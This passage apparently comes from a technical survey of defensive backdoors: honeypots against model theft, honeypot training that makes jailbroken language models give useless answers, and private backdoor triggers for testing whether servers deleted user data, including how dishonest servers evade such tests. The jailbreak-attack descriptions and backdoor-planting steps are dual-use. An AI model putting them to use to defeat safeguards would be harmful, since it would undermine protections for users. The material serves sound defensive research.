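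In the experiments, the thief sent 30,000 images to the classifier. Across four image collections and five extraction methods, the backdoor worked on 57% to 92% of images containing the pattern. It worked at least 78% of the time even when the thief used labels without probabilities, a setting that is difficult for some entangled watermarks. Copies of protected classifiers were at most 4.7 percentage points less accurate than copies of unprotected ones, so a thief might not notice anything wrong.

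The owner can use the pattern to show that a model is a copy, or to make the copy fail on any image. Wang and colleagues present the second use as a deterrent, but it could also harm people who use the copy without knowing where it came from. For ownership tests, they suggest treating a model as a copy if it gives the target label to at least, for example, 10% of patterned images. Copies of unprotected classifiers gave that label at most 2% of the time on images from other classes. But such a low threshold would make it easier to support a false claim with a transferable adversarial pattern.

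Wang and colleagues tried one detection method and one pruning method that a thief might use to find or remove the backdoor, and both failed. They did not test HoneypotNet against a thief who knew how it works and adapted the extraction to it, and the image trapdoors failed that kind of test.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) applies the honeypot idea to language model extraction. Its defence is meant to redirect the thief's queries during the extraction, instead of identifying the copy afterwards.

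### Language models that fail with useless answers

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train a language model so that a successful jailbreak is more likely to produce a useless answer. They plant no secret trigger. Attack programs often rely on a judge model to rate how harmful an answer is. A honeypot here is an answer that such a judge rates as harmful but that would not help anyone cause harm. In one example, the user asks how to build malware and the model's first instruction is to tap the Ctrl key three times.

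The training teaches the model to prefer a useless answer u to a harmful answer h. If s is an answer's average log-probability per token, the loss for this preference is

−log σ(β × (s(u) − s(h) − m)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), m is a margin, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. The loss falls as the useless answer becomes more probable relative to the harmful one. Other parts of the training make both less probable, so the model should still refuse if it can.

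Simko and colleagues checked 1,000 harmful answers and 1,000 honeypots. Each of four standard judges flagged between 91.8% and 96.2% of the harmful answers and between 84.3% and 94.9% of the honeypots. A stronger judge, told to look for usable instructions, flagged 78.2% of the harmful answers and 36.1% of the honeypots. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 4, people rated the harmful answers 3.38 and the honeypots 1.50, so some honeypots were at least slightly useful.

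They added this training to two defences, on two models with 8 billion weights each. One defence directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, and the other, circuit breakers, disrupts the internal activity that leads to them. They then attacked each model in two ways, by optimising the numbers that represent the prompt and by training another language model to write jailbreaks. Honeypot training reduced the attacks' success rate, averaged across judges, in seven of the eight settings. The average drop across all eight was about 12 percentage points.

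The table shows the results for the attacker that learned to write jailbreaks. The last two columns use the stronger judge.

| Model and defence | Attack success without honeypots | With honeypots | Usable answers without honeypots | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, lower probability | 78.6% | 59.9% | 58.1% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 47.4% | 54.6% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3, lower probability | 74.0% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
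| Qwen 3, circuit breakers | 72.8% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 8.3% |

Human ratings also show the improvement on Qwen 3. The average usefulness of its answers under attack fell from 2.43 to 1.71 with the first defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with circuit breakers. Accuracy on standard tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

Llama 3 with circuit breakers became easier to attack. Simko and colleagues chose the training settings using the other type of attack, and suggest that the preference for useless answers was too strong for this one. Even with honeypots, all four models failed more than half the time, averaged across the judges.

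An attacker who knows about the honeypots could use a better judge or optimise directly for usable answers. Simko and colleagues tested the second approach with prefix tuning, in which the attacker trains on a large collection of usable harmful answers to learn a short string of numbers to put before the prompt. Honeypot training did not consistently make the models more robust to this attack.

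## Checking that a server has deleted your data

Whoever trains a model plants its watermarks and trapdoors, but a private backdoor comes from someone who only supplies data, such as a user who uploads photographs to a company that trains a classifier on them. Privacy laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation oblige the company to erase the photographs if the user asks. The user can then send inputs to the company's server and read the model's answers, but cannot see whether the company has erased the photographs.

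The company has to erase the stored photographs and also change the model that learned from them so that it no longer reflects the data, which is called machine unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that exact unlearning produces a model that training without the data could have produced, usually by retraining. To save time, a company can split its data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. It then has to retrain only the model that used the deleted data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to imitate the result of retraining, which takes even less work, though a company can avoid the work entirely by ignoring the request.

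A company could use secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs to show that it had retrained the model. These methods require the company's cooperation and extra computation, and the company often has to reveal how the model works. Sommer and colleagues therefore proposed a test in 2020 that a user can run from outside, and published an extended version as *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022).

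### Why ordinary data makes a weak test

A user could send the deleted photographs to the model and check whether it still recognises them. This is a form of membership inference, which means guessing whether a model was trained on a particular example. The guess is usually based on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples in its training data.

Membership inference gives weak evidence if the model handles new examples almost as well as old ones. On EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, Sommer and colleagues trained a network that was 99.84% accurate on its training data and 98.99% accurate on new data. They then tested membership inference with 30 queries, allowing at most one in a thousand honest servers to be wrongly accused. The test missed 99.8% of the dishonest servers on EMNIST and 94.9% on CIFAR-10. When they allowed one in ten honest servers to be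 wrongly accused, it still missed 84.9% on EMNIST and 15.6% on CIFAR-10.

A private backdoor gives the model something to learn that it would not have learned from anyone else's data.

### The procedure

The user follows seven steps:

1. Choose a trigger and a target label at random, and keep both secret.
2. Add the trigger to some of the data, for example half of it, and change the labels of those samples to the target label.
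3. Submit all the data, marked and unmarked.
4. Once the model is in use, add the trigger to other samples, send them to the model and record the share p that receive the target label.
5. Estimate q, the share that would receive the target label if the model had never seen the trigger.
6. Ask the server to delete the data.
7. After the deletion is supposed to have happened, send n triggered samples anonymously, count how many receive the target label and decide whether to accuse the server.

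In the experiments, an image trigger was four randomly chosen pixels set to a fixed brightness. For text, the user replaced four of the last 15 words with words of their own. The model learns the trigger as in BadNets, but each user has a different trigger and marks only their own data.

Measuring p before the request shows whether the test can work. If p is close to the chance rate, either the model has not learned the backdoor or the company never trained the model on the user's data. In either case, a low count after the request would not be evidence that the company deleted the data.

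The user can estimate q in two ways. If the model is available before the user submits any data, the user can try the trigger on it then. Otherwise, the user can create another trigger, never submit it for training, and test it while measuring p.

The company may also keep training the model on new data, which can weaken a backdoor even if nothing has been deleted. Sommer and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 network for four more passes on 3,840 new unmarked images, a tenth the size of the original training set. The backdoors' success rate fell only slightly. The researchers recommend checking soon after the deletion request. Users who have not yet made a request can submit more marked data to refresh the backdoor.

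### Deciding whether to accuse the server

The user chooses between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the server deleted the data and each triggered sample receives the target label with probability q. Under the alternative, the server kept the data and this probability is p. The user accuses the server of keeping the data if at least a threshold number t of the triggered samples receive the target label.

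As in an ownership test, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The chance of accusing an honest server, α(t), is the probability of t or more matches when each has probability q. The chance of missing a dishonest one, β(t), is the probability of fewer than t matches when each has probability p.

Suppose the user sends five queries, with q = 0.1 and p = 0.8. On average, an honest server would produce 0.5 matches and a dishonest one would produce 4. The table shows the results for three possible thresholds.

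| Matches needed to accuse | Honest servers accused | Dishonest servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |

The user sets the threshold t to the smallest value that keeps α(t) within an acceptable limit. A limit of 1% gives a threshold of three. The chance of catching a server that kept the data is 1 − β, which Sommer and colleagues call the deletion confidence.

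More queries reduce both risks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, p was 95.67% and q was 7.75%. With 30 queries and a limit of one false accusation in a thousand, the threshold is nine matches. An honest server would reach it with a probability of 0.03%, whereas a threshold of eight would give 0.16%, which is over the limit. A dishonest server would produce almost 29 matches on average, and the chance that it would produce eight or fewer is about 4 in 10^24. (Read literally, the formula in the paper's theorem would set the threshold at eight, but the miss rates that Sommer and colleagues report fit the standard rule used here.)

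A user has to estimate p and q. If 28 of 30 triggered samples match before the request and two of 30 match with an unused trigger, the user would estimate p as 93.3% and q as 6.7%, and the threshold would be eight. But the true q could easily be higher. Sommer and colleagues suggest using a high estimate of q and a low estimate of p, so that the calculated confidence is, if anything, too low. With 95% confidence limits, the user would assume q is 19.5% and p is 80.5%. The threshold then rises to 14, and the chance of missing a dishonest server is still about 7 in a million.

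### Results for servers that do not try to evade the test

Sommer and colleagues tested the method on five collections of images and text in their 2020 paper and added ImageNet in the 2022 version. They divided each collection among simulated users. For every collection except ImageNet, they left a fifth of the users out of training to represent people whose data an honest server had deleted. Of the other users, 5% took part in the test and marked half of their training data. In these tests, dishonest servers kept the data but did nothing to hide the backdoors.

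On CIFAR-10, for example, 400 users contributed 96 training images each, and 20 of them took part in the verification. The model had to learn each private backdoor from about 48 marked images out of 38,400, or roughly one in 800, compared with one in ten in the BadNets recipe.

The table shows the average results, with the thresholds and miss rates for 30 queries and a false-accusation limit of one in a thousand. EMNIST and FEMNIST both contain handwritten digits, but FEMNIST groups them by writer. AG News contains news articles, and 20News contains newsgroup messages.

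| Data | Classes | Accuracy without marked data | Accuracy with marked data | p | q | Matches needed to accuse | Calculated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 10 | 98.99% | 98.92% | 95.60% | 10.98% | 10 | 3 in 10^22 |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 99.45% | 99.41% | 99.98% | 8.48% | 9 | 2 in 10^77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.03% | 90.54% | 95.67% | 7.75% | 9 | 4 in 10^24 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.13% | 75.54% | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2 | 2 in 10^34 |
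| AG News | 4 | 91.56% | 91.35% | 95.64% | 26.49% | 17 | 7 in 10^12 |
| 20News | 20 | 81.18% | 81.31% | 75.43% | 4.54% | 7 | 3 in 10^10 |

The number of classes largely determines the threshold. With four classes, an unmarked model matches about a quarter of the time by chance, so the user needs 17 matches before accusing the server. With a thousand classes, two matches are enough.

The largest drop in accuracy on normal inputs was 0.59 percentage points, on ImageNet, while accuracy on 20News rose slightly. Accuracy changed little even when every user took part. The backdoors worked more often when users marked a larger share of their data. On EMNIST, users could mark 90% of their data with almost no effect on the model's accuracy.

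The test can also work when only one user takes part. On EMNIST, a user with 50 marked samples achieved a backdoor success rate of 48.3% and would miss 3% of dishonest servers. With 100 marked samples, the success rate rose to 77.5% and the calculated miss rate fell to about 4 in 100 million.

### When two users' triggers resemble each other

The miss rate of 4 in 10^24 applies to a user whose p and q equal the averages. Real users differ, and Sommer and colleagues found that a few users whose data had been left out of training still had high backdoor success rates. They think this happened because other users, whose data was used in training, had similar triggers and the same target labels.

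Two users are very unlikely to have the same trigger, because the 784 pixels of an EMNIST image allow about 15.6 billion sets of four. But image networks learn to treat slightly shifted or rotated pictures alike, so a trigger can work if it resembles one in the training data. On EMNIST, such collisions became more common as more users took part. The average q hardly changed, but a few users measured a high rate.

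A few collisions can account for most of the risk of a false accusation. If one CIFAR-10 user in 200 has a trigger that still works 60% of the time after an honest deletion, the average q rises only from 7.75% to about 8%. But with a threshold of nine matches out of 30, that user would accuse the honest server 99.98% of the time. At least 0.5% of all users would make a false accusation, five times the intended limit. More queries would not help, because they would only measure the 60% more precisely.

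A user can detect some collisions by trying their own trigger on the model before submitting any data. Estimating q with a different trigger does not reveal these collisions, because that trigger may not resemble anyone else's. Neither method can detect a collision with someone who joins later.

### Pooling results

Sommer and colleagues' main remedy is for several users to combine their results. The users average their values of p and q and pool the matches from all their queries. In the calculation, they accuse the server only if the averages are far enough apart to keep the calculated miss rate below one in a thousand. The table shows how often a server that kept the data would go undetected when each user sends 30 queries.

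| Users | EMNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | AG News | 20News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.04% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.004% | 1.3% | 0 in simulation |
| 3 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.04% | 0 in simulation |

For a single user on CIFAR-10, the risk of missing a dishonest server is about one in 26, not 4 in 10^24. The higher figure is more realistic because it includes users whose own p and q are hard to tell apart. With three users, the risk is at most about one in 2,500 on every dataset.

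These figures measure only how often a dishonest server escapes detection, not how often users would falsely accuse an honest one, which is the more direct danger when triggers collide. Sommer and colleagues expect pooling to make false accusations much rarer too, but that depends on how the users estimate q.

Suppose three CIFAR-10 users pool 90 queries after the server has deleted their data, and one of them has the trigger that still works 60% of the time. They would get about 23 matches on average. If all three used the typical q of 7.75%, the threshold would be about 17, and they would probably accuse the honest server. If each had measured q with their own trigger, the average q would be about 25% and the threshold about 37, so the server would almost certainly pass. A server that kept the data would produce about 86 matches and fail with either threshold.

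Another remedy is for each user to plant several triggers with different target labels and rely on the one with the lowest success rate. If each trigger independently has a one in 200 chance of colliding, both triggers would mislead only one in 40,000 users who plant two. But the user has to divide their marked samples among the triggers, and a backdoor learned from fewer samples works less often. An organiser could also limit the number of participants or allow a wider range of triggers.

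### What a user needs in practice

The user must be able to change their data before submitting it and to influence its labels. This is easy if the company asks users to label their own examples, but impossible if the company collects data in a fixed format and labels it itself. Sommer and colleagues discuss Clearview AI, which builds a face-recognition system from photographs on the internet. Users do not submit labels to Clearview directly, so they suggest posting marked photographs through several social media accounts to link the photographs with a different identity.

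The user also needs at least a few dozen samples. Someone who has given a company only one or two photographs cannot plant a reliable backdoor, though they may be able to create more samples.

Finally, the server must not know who is sending the queries. Otherwise, it could keep a separate model trained without that user's data and use it only to answer that user. Anonymity networks such as Tor can hide where a query comes from, but not the account behind it if the service requires a login. In that case, participants can send queries for each other.

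These conditions make the test better suited to an organised group than to an individual. Sommer and colleagues propose that a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission recruit volunteers and give them software that marks their data and runs the test. Ordinary users would not have to do anything, and the volunteers could easily pool their results.

The company may object that the volunteers are planting hidden errors in its product. Sommer and colleagues reply that only the person who planted a backdoor knows its trigger, and that malicious users could plant backdoors anyway. A volunteer could still misuse or leak a trigger. A company that wants to check its own deletion process can avoid this problem by giving all the triggers a spare label that it never shows to customers. Users who distrust the company cannot rely on such a label, because it would reveal to the company which samples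 are marked.

### Making the marks harder to see

Four bright pixels are easy to find if someone looks for them. *Verifying in the Dark* (2024) therefore uses invisible triggers, so that the company cannot pick out the marked samples and treat them differently. It combines them with a training method that speeds up retraining after a deletion. According to *SMS* (2025), the resulting test is somewhat weaker.

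*SMS* also points out that a conventional backdoor links the model only to the marked samples, so the test can confirm the removal of those samples but not of the user's other data. Its method instead builds the signal into genuine samples. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also replace ordinary backdoors, but with pairs of samples. The user submits one kind for training and later checks the model's answers on the other, which the training should have influenced. They designed this partly because a server can fine-tune a model just enough to pass a backdoor test.

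### Leaving a federated model

Participants in federated learning send a server changes to a shared model instead of their data. A participant who leaves may want to check that the model no longer reflects their contributions. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *VeriFi*, began by testing whether these contributions fade on their own after a participant leaves. On CIFAR-10, the final model was 85% accurate on the departed participant's data, compared with 87% if that participant had stayed. The small difference suggests that the model does not forget a participant's data just because they leave. It also shows why accuracy on ordinary data is a poor test of forgetting, since the model learns much the same things from other participants' data.

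A participant in federated learning has more control than someone who uploads photographs, and can wait until just before leaving to plant a backdoor. In VeriFi, the participant announces their departure, fine-tunes their local copy of the model on triggered samples and sends the changes to the server. After the server combines these changes and performs the unlearning, the participant checks whether the backdoor still works over several rounds of training before leaving.

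How well this works depends on how the server combines the changes. Some servers average them, while others use rules that protect the model from malicious participants. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and Krum selects a contribution close to the others. A private backdoor produces an unusual contribution, so these rules tend to discard it. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where the server performed the unlearning by retraining.

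| How the server combines changes | Backdoor success before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.8% | 0% |
| Krum | 6.2% | 0% |
| Median | 9.8% | 0% |

With Krum or the median, the backdoor barely worked to begin with, so its absence later is weak evidence of deletion. The backdoors also worked no more often than chance on four datasets of higher-resolution images, including medical scans and faces. They were harder to plant as the model neared the end of training and when more participants contributed to each round.

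Gao and colleagues also object to backdoors because they leave a weakness in the model that everyone in the federation shares. They propose using unusual examples from the participant's own data instead. In one version, the participant finds examples that the shared model gets wrong, fine-tunes their copy to be more confident in the wrong answers, and sends the changes to the server. If the server has removed the participant's influence, the model's loss on these examples should rise sharply.

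After retraining, this loss rose from 12.3 to 28.1 under plain averaging, from 14.6 to 25.7 under Krum and from 12.1 to 27.1 under the median rule. But these marks reduced the model's final accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the backdoor. Gao and colleagues also found that their own marks faded as the model forgot the participant's other data, while the backdoor did not, so the backdoor's disappearance may be a poor indicator of what else the model has forgotten. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) concludes that the field still lacks a unified framework for such tests.

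### Putting the test into the deletion request

Except in the federated version, users have to plant a private backdoor before they know whether they will ever want their data deleted. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *TruVRF* that the method therefore can't be used for data people have already released.

*EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by hiding the test in the deletion request. Many approximate unlearning methods require the user to send the server the samples it should forget. With EVE, the user alters these samples slightly, so that unlearning them also makes the model misclassify a few other images. The user chooses these target images from those that the model was not trained on but classifies correctly before the request. If the model misclassifies them afterward, the server has probably carried out the unlearning.

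To find the right alteration δ, the user compares two changes to the model's weights. G is the change that would make the model misclassify the targets, and U(δ) is the change that unlearning the altered samples would cause. The user adjusts δ, within a size limit, to minimise

1 − cos(G, U(δ)),

so that both changes point in nearly the same direction. Calculating them requires the model's weights or a good copy, which a user with only black-box access would have to make by model extraction. The user also has to know which unlearning method the server will apply.

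Wang and colleagues tested EVE on four image collections, asking the server to forget between 0.6% and 2% of the data. In every case, the model misclassified all the targets after unlearning. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.98% before unlearning to 79.35% afterwards.

EVE was reportedly up to 160 times faster than a backdoor test, but most of this difference is the time needed to train the model. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor method took 613 seconds in total and EVE took 4, while training the model without any test took 599. The backdoor therefore added only about 14 seconds to the training, which the server had to do anyway.

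EVE reverses the logic of the private backdoor test by treating a changed answer as evidence that the server complied. Its null hypothesis is that the server did not perform the unlearning, so a false positive wrongly reassures the user. For ten classes, Wang and colleagues require the user to show that the model misclassifies more than 90% of targets. Their formula is unreliable for small samples because two errors in two queries are enough to pass, and a model with an error rate of exactly 90% would produce that result 81% of the time. By the exact binomial calculation, the user would need 29 errors in a row to reduce this risk below 5%. The 90% standard is very cautious, however, because a model that still classified the targets as before would get most of them right.

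The method works only for approximate unlearning. If a server retrains the model from scratch without the user's samples, the alterations never affect the model and the targets keep their correct labels. A user relying on EVE would then suspect the server, even though retraining is the most thorough way to delete the data.

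## What a passed deletion test does and does not show

If a user runs the private backdoor test after a deletion request, few matches show only that the trigger no longer works on the model that answered the queries. The user usually also wants to know whether the company has carried out the whole request, which covered all their photographs, marked and unmarked, everywhere the company stores them.

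| Claim | Does a low match count support it? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger no longer works | Yes, directly | The trigger worked before the request, and the server does not give this user special answers |
| The marked examples no longer influence the model | Yes | The server did not disable the trigger in some other way |
| None of the user's data influences the model | Indirectly | The server removed marked and unmarked examples together, as it would by retraining |
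| The company has erased the stored data | No | The test cannot examine storage |

Sommer and colleagues limit their method to one model that the company offers as a service. The company could pass the test and still have a backup of the photographs or another model trained on them.

A high match count is stronger evidence that the server kept the data than a low count is that the server deleted it. Apart from collisions between similar triggers, a model rarely returns the target label that often unless it has learned the trigger, but a low count can have several causes. The "deletion confidence" is therefore the chance of catching a server that kept the data and left the backdoor working, not the probability that the data is gone.

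Suppose that out of 100 companies, 90 delete the data, five ignore the request, and five keep the data but disable the trigger. A test that detects every working trigger catches the five that ignored the request. Of the 95 companies that pass, five still have the data in their models, and sending more queries would not identify them.

### Servers that clean their models

Sommer and colleagues tested a server that keeps the data and tries to remove the backdoors with Neural Cleanse. The server searched each user's data separately to reconstruct the triggers, then trained the model to ignore all the patterns it found. The table shows the results when 5% of users took part, each marking half of their data. The miss rates are for 30 queries and a limit of one false accusation in a thousand.

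| Data | Backdoor success without cleaning | After cleaning | Calculated miss rate after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 95.60% | 66.61% | 5 in 100,000 |
| FEMNIST | 99.98% | 71.03% | 4 in a million |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.67% | 75.90% | 1 in 7 million |
| ImageNet | 93.87% | 85.16% | 2 in 10^23 |

The test still worked for a user with average success rates. Cleaning was more effective against users who marked only a small share of their data and less effective when more users took part. With many participants on ImageNet, cleaning also reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to 72%. The server could not use Neural Cleanse on the news classifier, because the method changes inputs gradually, which is impossible with words.

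Better cleaning would weaken the test. Suppose the chance rate is 10% and a new cleaning method lowers the backdoor's success rate to 30%. With 30 queries, the user needs ten matches to accuse the server and would miss 59% of dishonest servers. With 100 queries, the threshold is 21 matches and the miss rate falls to 1.6%. But if cleaning lowers the success rate to 10%, the user cannot tell a dishonest server from an honest one, however many queries they make.

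A server could also try to evade the test with differential privacy, which limits the effect of each training example and adds noise to hide it. Sommer and colleagues consider this a poor strategy because each user marks many examples, so the server would have to hide a user's whole contribution. That takes much more noise and makes the model much less accurate unless the company has an enormous amount of data.

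Users can detect some cleaning by measuring the backdoor's success rate before they ask for deletion. If the rate is already low, they can try a less conspicuous trigger or a different kind of test.

This check does not help if the server waits for the request before it cleans the model. The request also reveals whose data the server should examine. The user would measure a high success rate before the request and a low one afterwards, as with an honest deletion.

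### A server that retrains with substitutes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, studied two dishonest servers that try to get past both backdoor tests and checks of the training log. In a log check, the server records every step of its retraining, and a verifier repeats the steps. The log passes if, at every step t,

‖wₜ − g(wₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ ε

and the batch of examples dₜ contains none of the deleted data. Here wₜ is the list of the model's weights after the step, g is the rule for updating them, and ε is the largest difference the verifier accepts as a rounding error.

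The forging server edits the log of the original training, rather than retraining, so that the deleted examples no longer appear. It also changes the weights slightly. In the experiments, most steps of the forged logs had errors below 0.001, so those steps would pass a check with that tolerance.

The substituting server does retrain, but whenever a batch would have contained a deleted example, it uses a similar example from the remaining data. Its log is genuine and passes even if the verifier tolerates no error.

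The table shows how often the private backdoor test would let each server pass. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Server | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request | 3 in 10^42 | 5 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^28 |
| Forges the log | 5 in 10^34 | 3 in 10^16 | 2 in 10^26 |
| Retrains with substitutes | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Retrains honestly | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

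The test detects the forging server because its model still depends on the marked examples. It cannot distinguish the substituting server from an honest one, because the backdoor relies on false labels. Suppose a user has put a trigger on a photograph of a car and labelled it "airplane". The substituting server replaces it with the most similar remaining example labelled "airplane", which is a real photograph of an airplane, so the new model never learns the trigger. If the deleted example is an unmarked photograph of a car, the server replaces it with a photograph of a similar car, which has a similar effect on the model.

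It is less clear how much the substituting server gains. Zhang and colleagues had each server delete 10% of the training data and measured the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, on the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, the original model scored 100% and an honestly retrained one 83.6%. The substituting server's model scored 82.4% or 83.8%, depending on how it chose the substitutes, so it seems to have retained almost nothing about the deleted images. The clearest sign of retained information was on MNIST, where one version scored 98.2% and the honestly retrained model 96.4%.

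Substitution also took slightly longer than honest retraining. Forging was the fastest option and kept the score on new CIFAR-10 images at 85.2%, compared with 83.1% after honest retraining. The backdoor test therefore caught the server that used forging, which had more to gain from cheating than the server that used substitution.

The substituting server cannot have erased the examples it was asked to delete from storage before retraining, because it had to consult them to choose the substitutes. It did arguably delete the data from its model, since it trained the model only on other people's examples.

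### Approximate unlearning and unmarked data

Retraining removes a user's marked and unmarked examples together, so if the backdoor disappears, that is evidence that the unmarked examples are gone too. Approximate unlearning only adjusts the finished model, which can affect marked and unmarked examples differently.

*SMS* demonstrates this on MNIST with an approximate method called variational Bayesian unlearning. As the unlearning progressed, the model's accuracy fell much faster on backdoored examples than on the user's ordinary ones, probably because the backdoor is a narrow rule that only a few examples support, while many other users' digits support what the model learned from the ordinary ones. A server that stopped as soon as the trigger failed could leave some of the ordinary examples' influence in the model.

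However, the slower fall does not prove that influence remains. A model will usually classify an ordinary digit correctly even if it has never seen that example, as the 96.4% score after honest retraining shows.

The backdoor can also remain after the server has deleted the data the user wanted removed. In another experiment, the user asked the server to remove a few ordinary images, and the server did so by exact unlearning. The backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked every time because its examples were still in the training set. The test therefore suits requests to delete all of a user's data, but could lead to a false accusation against the server after a smaller request.

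SMS tries to tie the mark to the ordinary data. The user blends a secret pattern, called a seed, into genuine images and keeps their correct labels. The server trains the model on two tasks at once, classifying each image and reconstructing it, by minimising

a × (classification loss) + b × (reconstruction loss),

where a and b set the weight of each task. To reconstruct the marked images well, the model has to learn the seed along with everything else in them. The user trains a small detector to recognise the seed in the reconstructions, and checks after the deletion request whether it has disappeared.

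The table shows the results when 0.6% of the training images carried a seed. CelebA consists of photographs of faces.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed detected before deletion | 100% | 97.67% | 95.38% |
| Seed detected after retraining | 0% | 0% | 2.05% |
| Other seeds correctly rejected, before deletion | 100% | 96.67% | 90.77% |
| Increase in training time over a model without a test | 38% | 43% | 40% |

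The seed also disappeared after approximate unlearning, but it had to be fairly visible to work well. When it made up 20% of the blend and was hard to see, the detector found it in only 65.67% of cases on CIFAR-10 before any deletion.

The paper supports the method with a proof that reconstructing an image requires more information about it than naming its class, so a seed requires the model to retain more information about the image than a backdoor does. But a model that has lost the seed may still retain the rest of the image, and the paper acknowledges that a dishonest server might erase only the seed.

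SMS also requires the server to cooperate by running the extra training task and letting users see the reconstructions. A private backdoor needs only the ordinary service.

### Outputs that imitate unlearning

A server controls the answers it sends, so it could change them without changing most of the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions. When someone asks the server to forget a whole class, it retrains only the last layer, which lowers the model's confidence on that class. When someone asks it to forget particular examples, it leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that detects those examples and returns the kind of answer the model gives for images it wasn't trained on.

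Both deceptions were tested on three image collections against three checks: accuracy on the deleted data, signs that an example was in the training set, and differences between the model's answers before and after unlearning. The deceptions passed 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% for individual examples.

Zhou and colleagues did not include a private backdoor test in this comparison. Their filter recognises only exact copies of the deleted examples, so it probably would not stop a user who puts the trigger on new images. But backdoor tests also have the general problem that the server controls the answers they rely on.

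Zhou and colleagues propose examining the activity inside the model instead. An auditor runs the deleted examples through the models from before and after the unlearning and measures four changes:

- which neurons are active
- how far the neuron activation vector has moved
- whether the same reference images still produce the most similar activity
- how closely the example still resembles others of its class

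The auditor also measures these changes for examples that the server was allowed to keep, because any further training would alter the model somewhat. The server passes only if at least two of the four changes are larger for the deleted examples than for the kept ones, by clearly more than chance would explain.

This method gave the right verdict on 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of example deletions, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptions. However, it often passed incomplete deletions. A server that removed only three quarters of the required data passed 84% of the time for classes and 65% for examples. A server that trained further on the deleted examples, which strengthened the model's memory of them, passed 3% of the time for classes and 7% for examples.

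The auditor needs to run both models in a software environment that reveals their internal activity, though not their weights. The auditor also has to be sure that customers are using the same model the company submitted for inspection. A regulator might be able to arrange this, but an ordinary user cannot.

### Auditing the unlearning method

Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee, or certificate. It limits how much the unlearned model can differ from one trained without the data. For any set S of possible models, the guarantee requires

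Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. The reference model comes from a procedure that uses only the remaining data. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier for one model than for the other. With ε = 5, it can be 148 times as likely, so only a small ε is a strong guarantee.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested such guarantees by repeating both training and unlearning. In each run, they included a random half of the candidate data in the training set and then had the method unlearn it. They used membership inference to guess from the resulting model which half they had included. If they guessed right more often than a given ε allows, the true ε had to be higher. The table shows their lower bounds on ε, with 95% confidence. The image results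 are for deletions chosen at random.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 images | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping, which limits the weights and adds noise (certified) | About 0 | Not tested |
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training to increase the loss on the deleted data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| A correction that uses the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 4.18 |

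The curvature method also has a certificate, but its proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. The method got the worst result on images. A company could therefore cite a published proof and still leave many traces of the deleted data in its model.

The gap between the methods looks larger than it is. For model clipping, a single example left too little trace to detect, so the auditors made guesses about six batches of 750 examples. By the paper's formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. For the other methods on CIFAR-100, they made guesses about 3,000 single examples, which allows much higher bounds.

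A bound near zero does not prove that unlearning worked. The bound for model clipping stayed near zero even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. Sarmasarkar and colleagues can show that a method fails, but a method may pass only because their guesses were too weak to expose a failure.

The audit evaluates a company's unlearning method, not its response to a particular deletion request. The auditor must be able to run the company's training and unlearning many times. Even if the method passes, a user would still need evidence that the company applied it to their data.

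### What other evidence can establish

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its weights or training. Behavioural tests need little computation and usually only black-box access, but they provide no formal guarantee of forgetting. Methods that examine weights or training can provide that guarantee, but they require far more access and computation.

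| Evidence | What it needs | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private backdoor | Marked data in the training set, and queries | The trigger has stopped working | The server may have disabled only the trigger |
| Membership inference | Queries, and often similar data and several comparison models | The model treats certain examples like ones it has never seen | Weak if the model handles new data almost as well as old data |
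| Repeating the training log | The weights and data at every step, and time to repeat the work | Training without the deleted data can produce this model | Forged logs, and substitution |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A server that produces the proof | The server followed the agreed procedure | Very heavy computation |
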